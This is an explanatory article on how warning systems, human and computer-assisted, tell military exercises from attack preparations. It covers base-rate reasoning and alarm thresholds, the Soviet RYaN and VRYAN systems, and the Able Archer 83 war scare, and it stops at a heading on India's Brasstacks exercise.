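# AI warning systems and the misreading of military exercises as attack preparations

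## How analysts tell an exercise from an attack

A military exercise is a rehearsal of military operations. Some exercises send troops, ships and aircraft into the field. Others, called command-post exercises, involve only headquarters staff, who fight an imagined war from their desks. A country watching from across the border can mistake either kind for the start of an attack, or mistake a real attack for an exercise. The branch of intelligence called indications and warning is responsible for telling them apart and warning of an attack in time. Its analysts watch for indicators, which are observable events they expect to see before an attack, such as an army cancelling leave or moving blood supplies forward.

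Analysts have used software to help tell exercises from attacks since the Cold War. Machine-learning systems now look for unusual activity in satellite images and other data, and armed forces have begun to use language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and write reports. A warning system is any organised set of indicators and people, with or without software, that produces warnings of attack. It can fail through a false alarm, which is a warning when no attack was coming, or a miss, which is a real attack that the system gave no warning of or that somebody explained away. No public case shows an AI system mistaking an exercise for an attack, so the evidence on whether automation makes that mistake more or less likely comes from the record of human judgements, experiments and related incidents.

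### Shared steps and telling ones

A general staff preparing a division for a field exercise has to do most of what it would do to send that division to war. It recalls soldiers from leave, loads tanks onto trains, moves fuel, sets up forward headquarters, opens radio networks and closes stretches of air or sea to civilian traffic. A good exercise resembles war as closely as the budget allows, so the exercises of an army that trains well look more like an attack.

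The differences lie mostly in things that an army would rather not pay for, or risk, in a rehearsal.

| Indicator | Usual in an exercise | Usual before an attack | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | Blanks and training rounds | War stocks move to the firing units | Live-fire exercises use real rounds |
| Field hospitals | Small medical posts for accidents | Surgical capacity for mass casualties near the front | Medical units rehearse too |
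| Blood | Little or none | Fresh stocks move forward | It spoils, so it moves late and gives short notice |
| Reserves | Limited call-ups with a release date | Large or open-ended call-ups | A government can announce a release that it does not carry out in full |
| Duration | Units go home on the stated date | Units stay on, or leave their equipment behind | Exercises overrun, and armies store equipment for the next one |
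| Leaders' movements | Normal diaries, perhaps a visit for the cameras | Cancelled trips, moves to protected command posts | Command-post exercises rehearse exactly this |

The last column matters as much as the others. Blackwell (2020), in *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, counted 208 land-based nuclear exercises by the United States and the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1990. The Soviet logistics exercises often moved actual nuclear weapons across the simulated battlefield, so an analyst who had put "warheads leave storage" at the top of the list would have raised the alarm over a drill. Blackwell also found that 59 of the 95 Soviet exercises were command-post exercises, against 36 of the 113 American ones. These need no field hospitals or trainloads of shells, so much of the table would be blank. The observer would have to rely on radio traffic and the whereabouts of senior people, the parts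 of an exercise that most resemble real attack preparations.

An advance announcement is another clue, but some armies hold snap exercises, which commanders call without notice, often to test readiness. Warning systems identify unusual activity by comparing it with a baseline, the record of normal activity. A rival can shift that baseline by repeating exercises. Egypt held yearly exercises at the Suez Canal from the late 1960s, and *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how, by October 1973, Israeli analysts expected troops to surge there every year.

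### From indicator to countermeasure

An indicator on a list is useful only if somebody acts on it. Copple, drawing on the strategist Thomas Mahnken, describes four steps between an enemy's action and an effective response. Intelligence collectors must observe the action, analysts must interpret it correctly, decision-makers must choose to act, and the measure they pick must help. If, for illustration, each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about two times in three. For similar reasons, Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning succeeds or fails by degrees, since the right warning can arrive too late or reach someone who does only half of what it calls for.

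American analysts sort warnings by how clear they are and how late they come. Strategic warning rests on high-level political and military evidence that a rival is preparing for war. Operational, or ambiguous, warning follows as military preparations become clearer. Tactical, or unambiguous, warning comes in the final days, in theory. Copple cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a case in which all three worked. Public statements and secret intelligence came months ahead, then mass movements towards the border, then field hospitals a few days before the bombardment. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found little agreement within American intelligence on how to define warning or its types. Copple sat in on a meeting where military planners argued for more than ninety minutes over what "unambiguous warning" meant and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

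The vocabulary matters more because acting on a warning has drawbacks. A government that believes one may call up reservists, disperse its aircraft, send ships to sea or raise the alert level of its missiles. These steps cost money, pull people out of their jobs and take days, and the rival can see nearly all of them. In 1973, Israel planned on 48 hours of clear notice because its reserves needed that long to mobilise. Governments have to start such countermeasures early, but the indicators that best separate an attack from an exercise tend to arrive last.

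Copple argues that planners should stop waiting for unambiguous warning and base their plans on ambiguous warning instead. This is good advice for a state that mainly fears missing an attack. But exercises also produce ambiguous evidence, so a plan that reacts to such evidence will also react to exercises. Copple says little about this drawback.

### Signals, noise and expectation

The modern study of warning starts with the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a surprise that did not involve an exercise. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined what American officials knew before the raid. She divided the evidence into signals, which pointed to what Japan was about to do, and noise, which was everything else, including good evidence for other targets. She found that the United States failed to see the attack coming because it had too much irrelevant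 material, not because it lacked the relevant material (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). Signals that looked unmistakable afterwards had been ambiguous at the time, and some had even seemed inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii. An hour before the raid, radar operators on Oahu detected the incoming aircraft, but the duty officer took them for American B-17s flying in from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

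When a large exercise takes place near a border, analysts can easily see the tanks, but the tanks are consistent with both an exercise and preparations for an attack. At Pearl Harbor, the problem was to find a faint signal among a mass of irrelevant information. Better sensors and faster sorting help a great deal with finding faint signals, but they help tell an exercise from an attack only if they pick up something that one of the two explanations cannot account for.

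The same evidence can fit both an exercise and an attack. Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) compares this kind of problem to looking at a ball with one eye. Without other clues, a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball make the same image on the retina. In one of his examples, from April 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway but expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted a breakout and an invasion equally well, and both governments took it as confirmation of a breakout. Jervis adds that the longer two destinations share a route, the more information an observer needs to tell which one the ships are heading for. Exercises and attacks have many preparatory steps in common, so analysts need a lot of information to tell them apart.

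In the meantime, analysts judge by what they expect. Jervis's first hypothesis is that people fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, and that they do this more when the information is more ambiguous. He draws on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards with the suit colours reversed. The subjects took longer to recognise these than ordinary cards and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. Once they had partly confirmed a guess, almost nothing would change their minds. Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, called the equivalent failing in governments a "poverty of expectations".

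Jervis argues that nobody can interpret facts without a theory and that a good theory should survive a few observations that don't fit it, so he doesn't advise analysts simply to be more open-minded. Churchill fitted each of Hitler's moves into his prior view just as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view happened to be correct. Jervis recommends that decision-makers write down in advance what evidence would count against their view and assign someone to argue for the unpopular one.

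Two more of Jervis's hypotheses apply to exercises. Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile, and their behaviour as more centralised and coordinated, than they are. A naval drill, a rail movement and a minister's cancelled trip may have three unconnected causes, but an observer who expects war will see one plan. Jervis offers these only as hypotheses. He supports them with historical episodes and laboratory work on individuals, and he warns that findings about individuals apply to organisations only with great care. His claim about hostility rests on an impression that there "seem to be more cases" of exaggerated threats than of overlooked ones, and he gives no count.

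Richard Betts, another political scientist, asked why governments keep failing despite so many inquiries and reforms. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts 1978) argues that reorganisation cannot cure the problem, because it comes from ambiguous evidence and divided judgement, and that reforms fade anyway. Betts attributes the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who dismiss correct estimates. He also argues that worst-case analysis creates new problems as it solves old ones, as do the devil's advocates Jervis had recommended. His later book, *Surprise Attack*, argues more bluntly that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings they get.

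Wohlstetter and Betts disagree less than this suggests, but their difference in emphasis matters a lot for automation. If warnings fail because nobody can pick the signal out of the noise, a machine that reads everything should help. If they fail because a president or a chief of staff does not believe the analysts, that leader may disbelieve the machine too or, worse, believe it because it seems impartial.

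### The other side's view

The state holding the exercise can also misjudge how others see it. Jervis's twelfth hypothesis is that when actors don't try to hide their intentions, they assume that others read those intentions correctly. An army that knows it is only training finds it hard to imagine that anyone could think otherwise. Jervis quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield, who called the result "Hobbesian fear". You know that you mean the other party no harm, but he cannot see inside your mind and can never be as certain of this as you are.

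In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, measures that a state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival's response then makes the first state less safe. Warning systems are part of this loop. When state A mobilises because it has read B's exercise as a threat, A's mobilisation appears on B's list of indicators, and B now has better grounds for alarm than A had. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, describes how both overestimating and underestimating a threat can lead to war. Exaggerated fear can lead through arms races and spirals of conflict to a pre-emptive strike, and misplaced calm can lead to a failure to prepare or deter.

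*Exercises and Adversaries* (Garrett, Ford and colleagues, 2016), a student study for the RAND Corporation, collected data on over 200 large exercises held between 1969 and 2016. It sorts the risks into accidents, increased hostility, reciprocity (the rival responds in kind) and outright crises. In its scheme, risk depends on the political relationship between the two states and on how threatening the exercise looks, which increases with its size, secrecy and closeness to the rival's territory. The scheme is sensible, but the study cannot show how often exercises do harm, because the team found its exercises through press releases and news reports and tested the scheme on cases it already knew had gone badly.

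Of these factors, secrecy is the easiest to change. Rivals can take confidence-building measures, such as announcing exercises in advance, which should make their intentions easier to read. Cold War experience suggests that an exercise itself is unlikely to communicate much. Blackwell concluded from four decades of nuclear exercises that "the intended message was rarely received." Soviet planners watched NATO's exercises and concluded that any European war would quickly turn nuclear, while NATO concluded from Soviet exercises that Moscow would go nuclear first. Blackwell was judging the overall pattern, having found no records that match what one side meant by a particular exercise with how the other side interpreted it.

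Even complete openness cannot always show whether an army is exercising or preparing to attack. Jervis notes that a state often does not know how it will act in conditions that have not yet arisen. A leader can send an army to the border to train and to threaten, and decide only later whether to use it. Until then, the question has no true answer, and a warning system should report a probability.

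### What a warning is worth

An estimate of the chance that a build-up precedes an attack starts from a base rate, which is how often attacks follow build-ups of that kind, before anyone looks at the particular evidence. Suppose that 1 build-up in 200 precedes an attack, and that a warning system flags 95% of attack preparations and 5% of exercises. Over 200 build-ups, the system will very probably flag the one attack, but it will also flag about ten of the 199 exercises. Only about 9% of its warnings will be correct.

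Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in one line when it takes the form of odds:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. This system flags 95% of attacks and 5% of exercises, so its warnings have a likelihood ratio of 19. Before a warning, the odds of an attack are 1 to 199. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 199 after a warning, a probability of 8.7%, which is about 17 times the starting probability. If the system raises no flag, the chance of attack falls to about 1 in 3,800. For its warnings to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 199, which means flagging fewer than one exercise in 200 while still catching 95% of attacks.

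A second indicator can help. If it also has a likelihood ratio of 19 and is independent of the first, the odds rise to 361 to 199, or 64%. But independent indicators are hard to find. Rail traffic, radio traffic and fuel deliveries all rise together in any large exercise, so an analyst who already knows that one is under way learns almost nothing from the second and third. Their likelihood ratio, given the first, is close to 1. The course of the German ships in 1940 also had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Jervis makes the same point when he writes that, in choosing between two theories, only the data that one of them cannot explain should count.

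The absence of a signal also has a likelihood ratio. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applied this kind of updating to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread at the time.

The figure of 1 in 200 is an illustration, and nobody has a firm number to replace it because the rate depends on which build-ups one counts. Garrett and colleagues cite reports that Russia held more than 4,000 exercises in 2015, and note that it used exercises as cover for its invasions of Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014. The 2014 exercise involved 150,000 personnel. If the comparison group is every Russian exercise, a base rate of 1 in 4,000 may be too high, and the system's warning would be right less than 0.5% of the time. If the group is very large exercises on the border of a neighbour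 with which Moscow is in open dispute, the rate might be 1 in 10, and the same warning would be right 68% of the time. Choosing the comparison group is a political judgement about the rival, and it can affect the warning's reliability more than the quality of the sensors does.

### Where to set the alarm

Most warning systems, human or automated, in effect give each build-up a score and raise the alarm when it passes some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The table shows what would happen at three thresholds over 10,000 build-ups, 50 of them real attacks. It uses the system from the example and the same base rate of 1 in 200, and assumes that the scores of exercises and of attack preparations follow two bell curves of equal width.

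| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Exercises flagged | False alarms | Misses | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 1,990 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 498 | 2.5 | 9% |
| High | 76% | 0.5% | 50 | 12 | 43% |

No row is best in itself. Only an indicator that separates the two curves further can reduce the errors in both columns at once. American tornado forecasters have faced the same trade-off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how their false alarms fell after about 2011 while detection and lead time got worse.

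The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A warning is worth acting on when the odds of attack exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. At the odds in the example, roughly 1 to 10.5, acting makes sense if a miss would do more than about ten and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. For a small country facing invasion it easily could, and a leader who dismissed a 9% warning because it was probably wrong would be making a mistake. Blum and Paté-Cornell reach a similar conclusion about 1941, when any one attack was unlikely but the consequences were serious enough to make a warning valuable. Jervis also accepts this, and says that decision-makers who overestimate hostility may not serve their own values by correcting the habit.

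The rule doesn't account for the security dilemma, because it assumes that a false alarm wastes only a fixed amount of fuel and working time. Between nuclear-armed rivals, a false alarm that frightens the other side into striking first could do as much harm as a missed attack, and then acting makes sense only when an attack is more likely than not. Governments can make the choice easier by matching the response to the probability, with quiet, inexpensive measures at 9% and visible ones only at much higher probabilities.

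False alarms also make people less alert to later warnings. Betts wrote in 1978 that "making warning systems more sensitive reduces sensitivity". The History News Network article *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that earlier warnings which came to nothing had lowered America's guard before Pearl Harbor. Betts reports that Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, wrongly expected war in May 1973 and by October could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers, though this account rests on a personal communication from one scholar.

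The table shows how this can happen. At the middle threshold, commanders get about ten false alarms for every real one. If that leads them to ignore half of all warnings, they respond to fewer than 48% of attacks, even though the system detects 95%. That is worse than using the high threshold with commanders who trust it. *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) makes the same argument about computer alerting tools in general. Some of the alarms counted as false may also have been correct. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's observation that if an attacker calls off the operation because the victim has become alert, the analysts' success looks exactly like an error.

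The opposite reaction is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, although Gadala and colleagues caution that different authors mean different things by the term. For every real attack, a commander with this bias who used the system in the example would respond to about ten exercises as if they were attacks.

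## RYaN, the Soviet computer warning system, and Able Archer 83

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to build a computer-assisted system to warn of a Western nuclear first strike. The KGB, its security and foreign intelligence service, began the work in 1979, when it told one of its research institutes to find ways of getting early warning of such an attack. Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, launched the system in May 1981 at a closed conference in Moscow. Its name, RYaN, comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what historians know about it comes from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which helped the KGB to develop it. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, 2014) introduces and interprets translations of these files.

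### What the KGB's stations watched

In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London station a permanent order to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack. The order listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to identify likely shelters and evacuation sites, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people who would decide on a nuclear strike, as well as the heads of churches and banks. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board declassified in 2015, found that headquarters expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Headquarters also wanted a report every two weeks, whether or not there was anything new.

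By 1986 the tasks had grown into a catalogue of 292 indicators, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), a history based on Warsaw Pact archives, gives examples such as unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums evacuating their collections, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. The catalogue also listed large exercises themselves as indicators because they raised the combat readiness of American strategic forces, although they do this every year, whether or not an attack is coming.

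The Stasi reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77%, "to varying degree". This figure does not measure how well the indicators distinguished an attack from ordinary activity. If, for illustration, each of the 226 had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing in any two weeks for some innocent reason, a two-week report would contain four or five indicators on average even with no attack in preparation. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three contributors to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would predict an attack.

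According to Fischer, the list was so long because neither service had what the KGB most wanted, an agent who could report an American decision to attack, so they fell back on things that anyone could see and count. Some of these were strange because they reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war. Fischer suspects that the KGB's institute drew on memories of the German invasion of 1941. Slaughtering cattle and stockpiling oil make much more sense for a country that expects weeks of mobilisation than for one that could launch its missiles on short notice.

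### The VRYAN model

The KGB also had a computer model, which the Advisory Board calls VRYAN, with an initial V for the Russian word for "surprise". The KGB developed it in the 1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power between the two sides. Military and economic specialists supplied a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the elements were, but reported that the specialists based them on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, including secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month.

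The model fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold; below it, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security |

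The Board's account, which is heavily redacted at this point, also mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, which did not seem to be part of any military plan.

These thresholds depended on KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model could not test this assumption, and there was some evidence against it, since the United States had held a far greater nuclear advantage in the 1950s without attacking. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the assumption determined VRYAN's prior odds of an attack, before any evidence of preparations came in. A bad year for the Soviet economy would presumably have raised the apparent danger, whatever American forces were doing.

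The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it offered no direct evidence. Miles found plenty of doubt about computers in intelligence work. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American systems often mistook flocks of geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought the Soviet government should be just as sceptical of its own systems. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

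### How the reports fed on themselves

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, described RYaN as a vicious circle. Moscow required its stations to report alarming information even if the officers doubted it. According to the Advisory Board, none of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was near, and two told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They still sent what they could find, without context and without naming specific sources. These reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

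In March 1984 the London station reported on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. It had found the story in a British newspaper, but sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for over three years. The same month, a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs, and headquarters singled out this report for praise.

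If officers will send an alarming report whether or not an attack is coming, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Moscow apparently treated such reports as new evidence. Its demand for a report every two weeks could have helped, because a series of reports with nothing alarming in them is evidence against an attack. But officers in London often failed to send them, and Moscow had to issue reminders.

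This account covers one station and seems to depend heavily on Gordievsky. Fischer quotes a different view from Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, who called RYaN window dressing that "boiled down to" regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union.

### A learned model in VRYAN's place

Like VRYAN, a modern machine-learning warning system combines many weighted inputs, and its designers must decide what it should treat as a sign of danger. If they train it to flag unusual activity and call the flags warnings, they are assuming that unusual activity is threatening, much as the KGB's analysts assumed that weakness invites attack. Neither kind of model has data on real attacks, because nobody has launched a surprise nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed rival. The KGB's specialists used the Second World War instead, and nobody could check whether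 a score of 60 was safe or a score of 40 was dangerous. The designers of a modern nuclear warning system would have no better examples.

Specialists chose VRYAN's weights, whereas a learned model would fit its weights to data. Developers have plenty of data on ordinary days and on exercises, so they can test how often the model raises a false alarm, which VRYAN's designers apparently never did. They still cannot measure how often it would miss a nuclear attack. They would also find it harder to question a particular judgement. A Soviet economist who disagreed with one of VRYAN's weights could in principle have looked it up and argued for a different number, but the individual weights in a neural network rarely mean anything on their own.

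VRYAN would also have reacted more slowly than a model that reads satellite images or radio traffic. Its score depended on economies and arsenals, which change slowly, so a single exercise could hardly have changed it much. The model can react the same day, which makes it more useful for warning but also more likely to mistake an exercise for an attack.

Replacing the model would not in itself break the vicious circle. If a modern system's alerts led analysts to search one place more closely, and the system then counted everything they found there as new evidence, it would have the same problem as the KGB's London station.

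### What happened in November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual command-post exercise for practising the release of nuclear weapons. The exercise closed the Autumn Forge 83 series, which also included large troop movements. In the script, as Miles describes it, Soviet forces crossed into West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons, and NATO answered with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on East European cities. When these failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack.

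Able Archer 83 had several new features. NATO tested new procedures and a new message format for releasing nuclear weapons. In earlier years its forces had been at General Alert, the highest stage, throughout the exercise, but this time they simulated moving from normal readiness through each alert phase. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence for Autumn Forge, although Jones had earlier given the number of soldiers as 16,000.

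In his part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Nate Jones finds several matches between these events and the RYaN catalogue. The catalogue listed large troop transfers by the types of transport aircraft that the Americans used, and the preparation of protective gear against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which the exercise's staff put on when they moved to an alternate headquarters. It also listed significant changes in communications, including the transmission of orders to deploy nuclear weapons, which was the main purpose of Able Archer. But the catalogue that Jones used dates from November 1984, a year after the exercise, so some of its indicators may have been included because the KGB had watched Able Archer.

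Leaders' schedules, by contrast, showed no signs of war. Miles reports that the US National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice-President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, spent two of the five days in Bonn with the West German chancellor.

The Soviet response began before the exercise. The Advisory Board lists more than 36 intelligence flights, considerably more than in earlier years, and reports that helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. From 4 to 10 November, the Soviet air force stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably, the Board thought, to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November, the KGB told its stations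 in Western Europe to report on the increased alert status of American bases.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert level and recommended that American forces not raise theirs in response. American commanders in Europe did not know of any particular tension between the superpowers and had received no guidance on what a change in Soviet behaviour might mean. The flight stoppage did not seem abnormal at first because it overlapped with the holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution. US intelligence did not learn until after the exercise that some other Soviet units had raised their readiness. The Board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

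If Perroots had recommended matching the Soviet alert, as a cautious officer might have, KGB stations would have had a real alert at American bases to report, and Moscow could have taken it as support for its suspicion. His decision prevented that, but it is a poor general rule, because an officer who made the same decision on the same evidence before a real attack would have left American aircraft exposed on the ground.

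### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The Advisory Board concluded that the war scare was real, at least for some Soviet leaders. It studied hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and considered Able Archer alongside several years of expensive Soviet preparations. These preparations cost more than the Soviet government would have needed to spend just to frighten Western voters. From 1981, the navy required submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days. In January 1983, the armed forces created a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. Moscow cut production of commercial aircraft by about 14% in favour of military transports, and in 1984 it stopped lending army trucks and soldiers for the harvest, a step it had last taken before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

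The Board also had reason to think that an exercise in particular would worry Moscow. When the Warsaw Pact rehearsed its defence against a surprise attack, NATO always attacked under cover of a large exercise. Soviet plans for a pre-emptive attack on NATO also used an exercise as cover, and Miles notes that the Soviet Union had moved troops into Czechoslovakia this way in 1968. Soviet planners could easily expect NATO to do the same.

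But the Board was more cautious about Able Archer itself than later retellings suggest. It thought Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack, and that some forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter one. It admitted that it was hard to judge how deep this concern was and that US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never expected a strike and never considered launching one. Part of his case is that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and until early 1985 its documents usually called it a "problem" to solve. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The two services were still arguing about which indicators to include. Miles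 thinks nobody would have relied on such a system to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

Miles also shows that the Warsaw Pact knew a great deal about the exercise. An East German military report described the exercise's script beforehand and explained that the move to nuclear war served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. A Soviet general staff officer recalled that his side listened to NATO's nuclear release communications and believed it would recognise a real order. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer.

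The Politburo held an emergency meeting on 2 September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It held none about Able Archer, and its next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. Miles also points to the night of 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system wrongly reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. The alarm was a sensor error and involved no exercise, but Miles reasons that commanders who lived in fear of a surprise attack would have questioned Petrov's decision. His argument has some force, but it relies on one quick decision made six weeks before Able Archer.

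Miles's argument about RYaN is more convincing about the computer system and the catalogue than about the collection effort. KGB stations already had their orders in February 1983 and were sending reports, regardless of the state of the software. Miles and the Board may also be describing different computer systems. The VRYAN system the Board described compared national power and was already in use, while the system in the Stasi files was supposed to process indicators and was not ready. No source establishes how the two were connected.

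The Soviet alerts are the hardest part of the evidence to explain. Miles sees them partly as routine holiday precautions and partly as a reminder to Washington that Soviet forces were ready. But the Board reports that the Soviets ordered many of the steps in secret to avoid detection by US intelligence, which would have made them a poor reminder. Miles's argument from the dates is more convincing. He says the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when a real attack would have been most likely. The Board thought the alert had ended by 11 November, which weakens his argument but does not refute it.

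Witnesses on both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Gordievsky had defected, and a dramatic story helped his standing in the West. Historians have not found the KGB telegram that he said had raised the possibility that a countdown to nuclear war had begun. Retired Soviet generals had little reason to admit that they had misread an exercise. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the General Staff, dismissed Gordievsky's account in 1991 and said that war "was not considered imminent", but the Board has a report of him saying in 1984 that war was "imminent".

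Fischer, who in the 1990s wrote a CIA study of the war scare, has since changed his mind. He admitted that the tone of Gordievsky's documents had mesmerised commentators, himself most of all. After reading the Stasi files, he described the Soviets as nervous, "but not to the point of shaking in their boots". He cites a private talk in 1981 in which Andropov told the Stasi's chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Fischer still thinks that Soviet and East German leaders were genuinely afraid, but that the threats they feared were often exaggerated or imaginary.

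The two main accounts conflict less when the fears of Soviet commanders and political leaders are considered separately. The Board's evidence for November 1983 mostly concerns air forces and military commanders, while Miles's best evidence concerns the Politburo. Commanders can take precautions against an attack they think unlikely, without alarming their political leaders. Neither account shows that the Politburo expected an attack, or that a computer's output set off the alerts.

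RYaN also continued after fear declined. According to the Board, the KGB's sense of urgency faded from mid-1984. Yet in July 1984 the KGB created a new 300-post division for RYaN. The Stasi began systematic collection only in 1985, and the monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack continued until April 1989, well into the thaw between the superpowers. The size of a warning system and the number of its reports are therefore poor measures of how worried its owners are.

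### The American estimates of 1984

American analysts had the opposite problem. In the spring of 1984, the Soviet armed forces carried out the most comprehensive rehearsal for nuclear war that US intelligence had detected. It included 33 missile launches, more than 148 surface ships and the largest dispersal of ballistic missile submarines on record. In a joint estimate of this and other unusual activity that May, the US agencies wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They argued that each Soviet action had its own sufficient military or political explanation. They treated the response to Able Archer as a somewhat larger than usual counter-exercise.

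In June, the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memorandum from the government's warning specialists about a "rather stunning array of indicators". Casey pointed out that many of the Soviet steps carried large costs and so were more than bluster. Reagan called the events "really scary". A second estimate in August nevertheless repeated the conclusion of the first almost word for word.

The Advisory Board found that the analysts had drawn conclusions from missing evidence. They assumed that Soviet units on which they had no information had not raised their readiness. In August, they also stressed that they saw no sign of the supply and economic preparations needed for a major war, but other officials later told the Board that American technical systems had not been tuned to look for such long-range activity. The absence of a signal is informative only if the observer would probably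 have seen it.

The analysts could also dismiss almost any indicator by calling it part of an exercise. When high-level Warsaw Pact command posts appeared in 1984, the August estimate attributed them to a one-time exercise. The exercise ended, but the command posts stayed in operation long after the estimate came out.

If Miles is right about the Politburo, the 1984 estimates reached roughly the correct conclusion, and he thinks evidence from Soviet-bloc archives supports the first of them. But the Board mostly criticized the estimates' method, and much of that criticism holds whether or not he is right. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and weigh both how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. If Washington had believed Soviet leaders were afraid when they were only making propaganda, it would probably have behaved a little more carefully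 than it needed to. Believing they were bluffing when they were afraid would have been worse, because Washington might have gone on holding exercises that frightened them further.

Like Jervis, a CIA review panel had recommended that analysts state in advance what would change their conclusions, and the Board endorsed this. The analysts who attributed the command posts to an exercise could have stated when they expected the posts to close. Once that date passed with the posts still open, someone would have had a reason to reopen the question.

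## Brasstacks, 1986–87: an Indian exercise and Pakistan's countermoves

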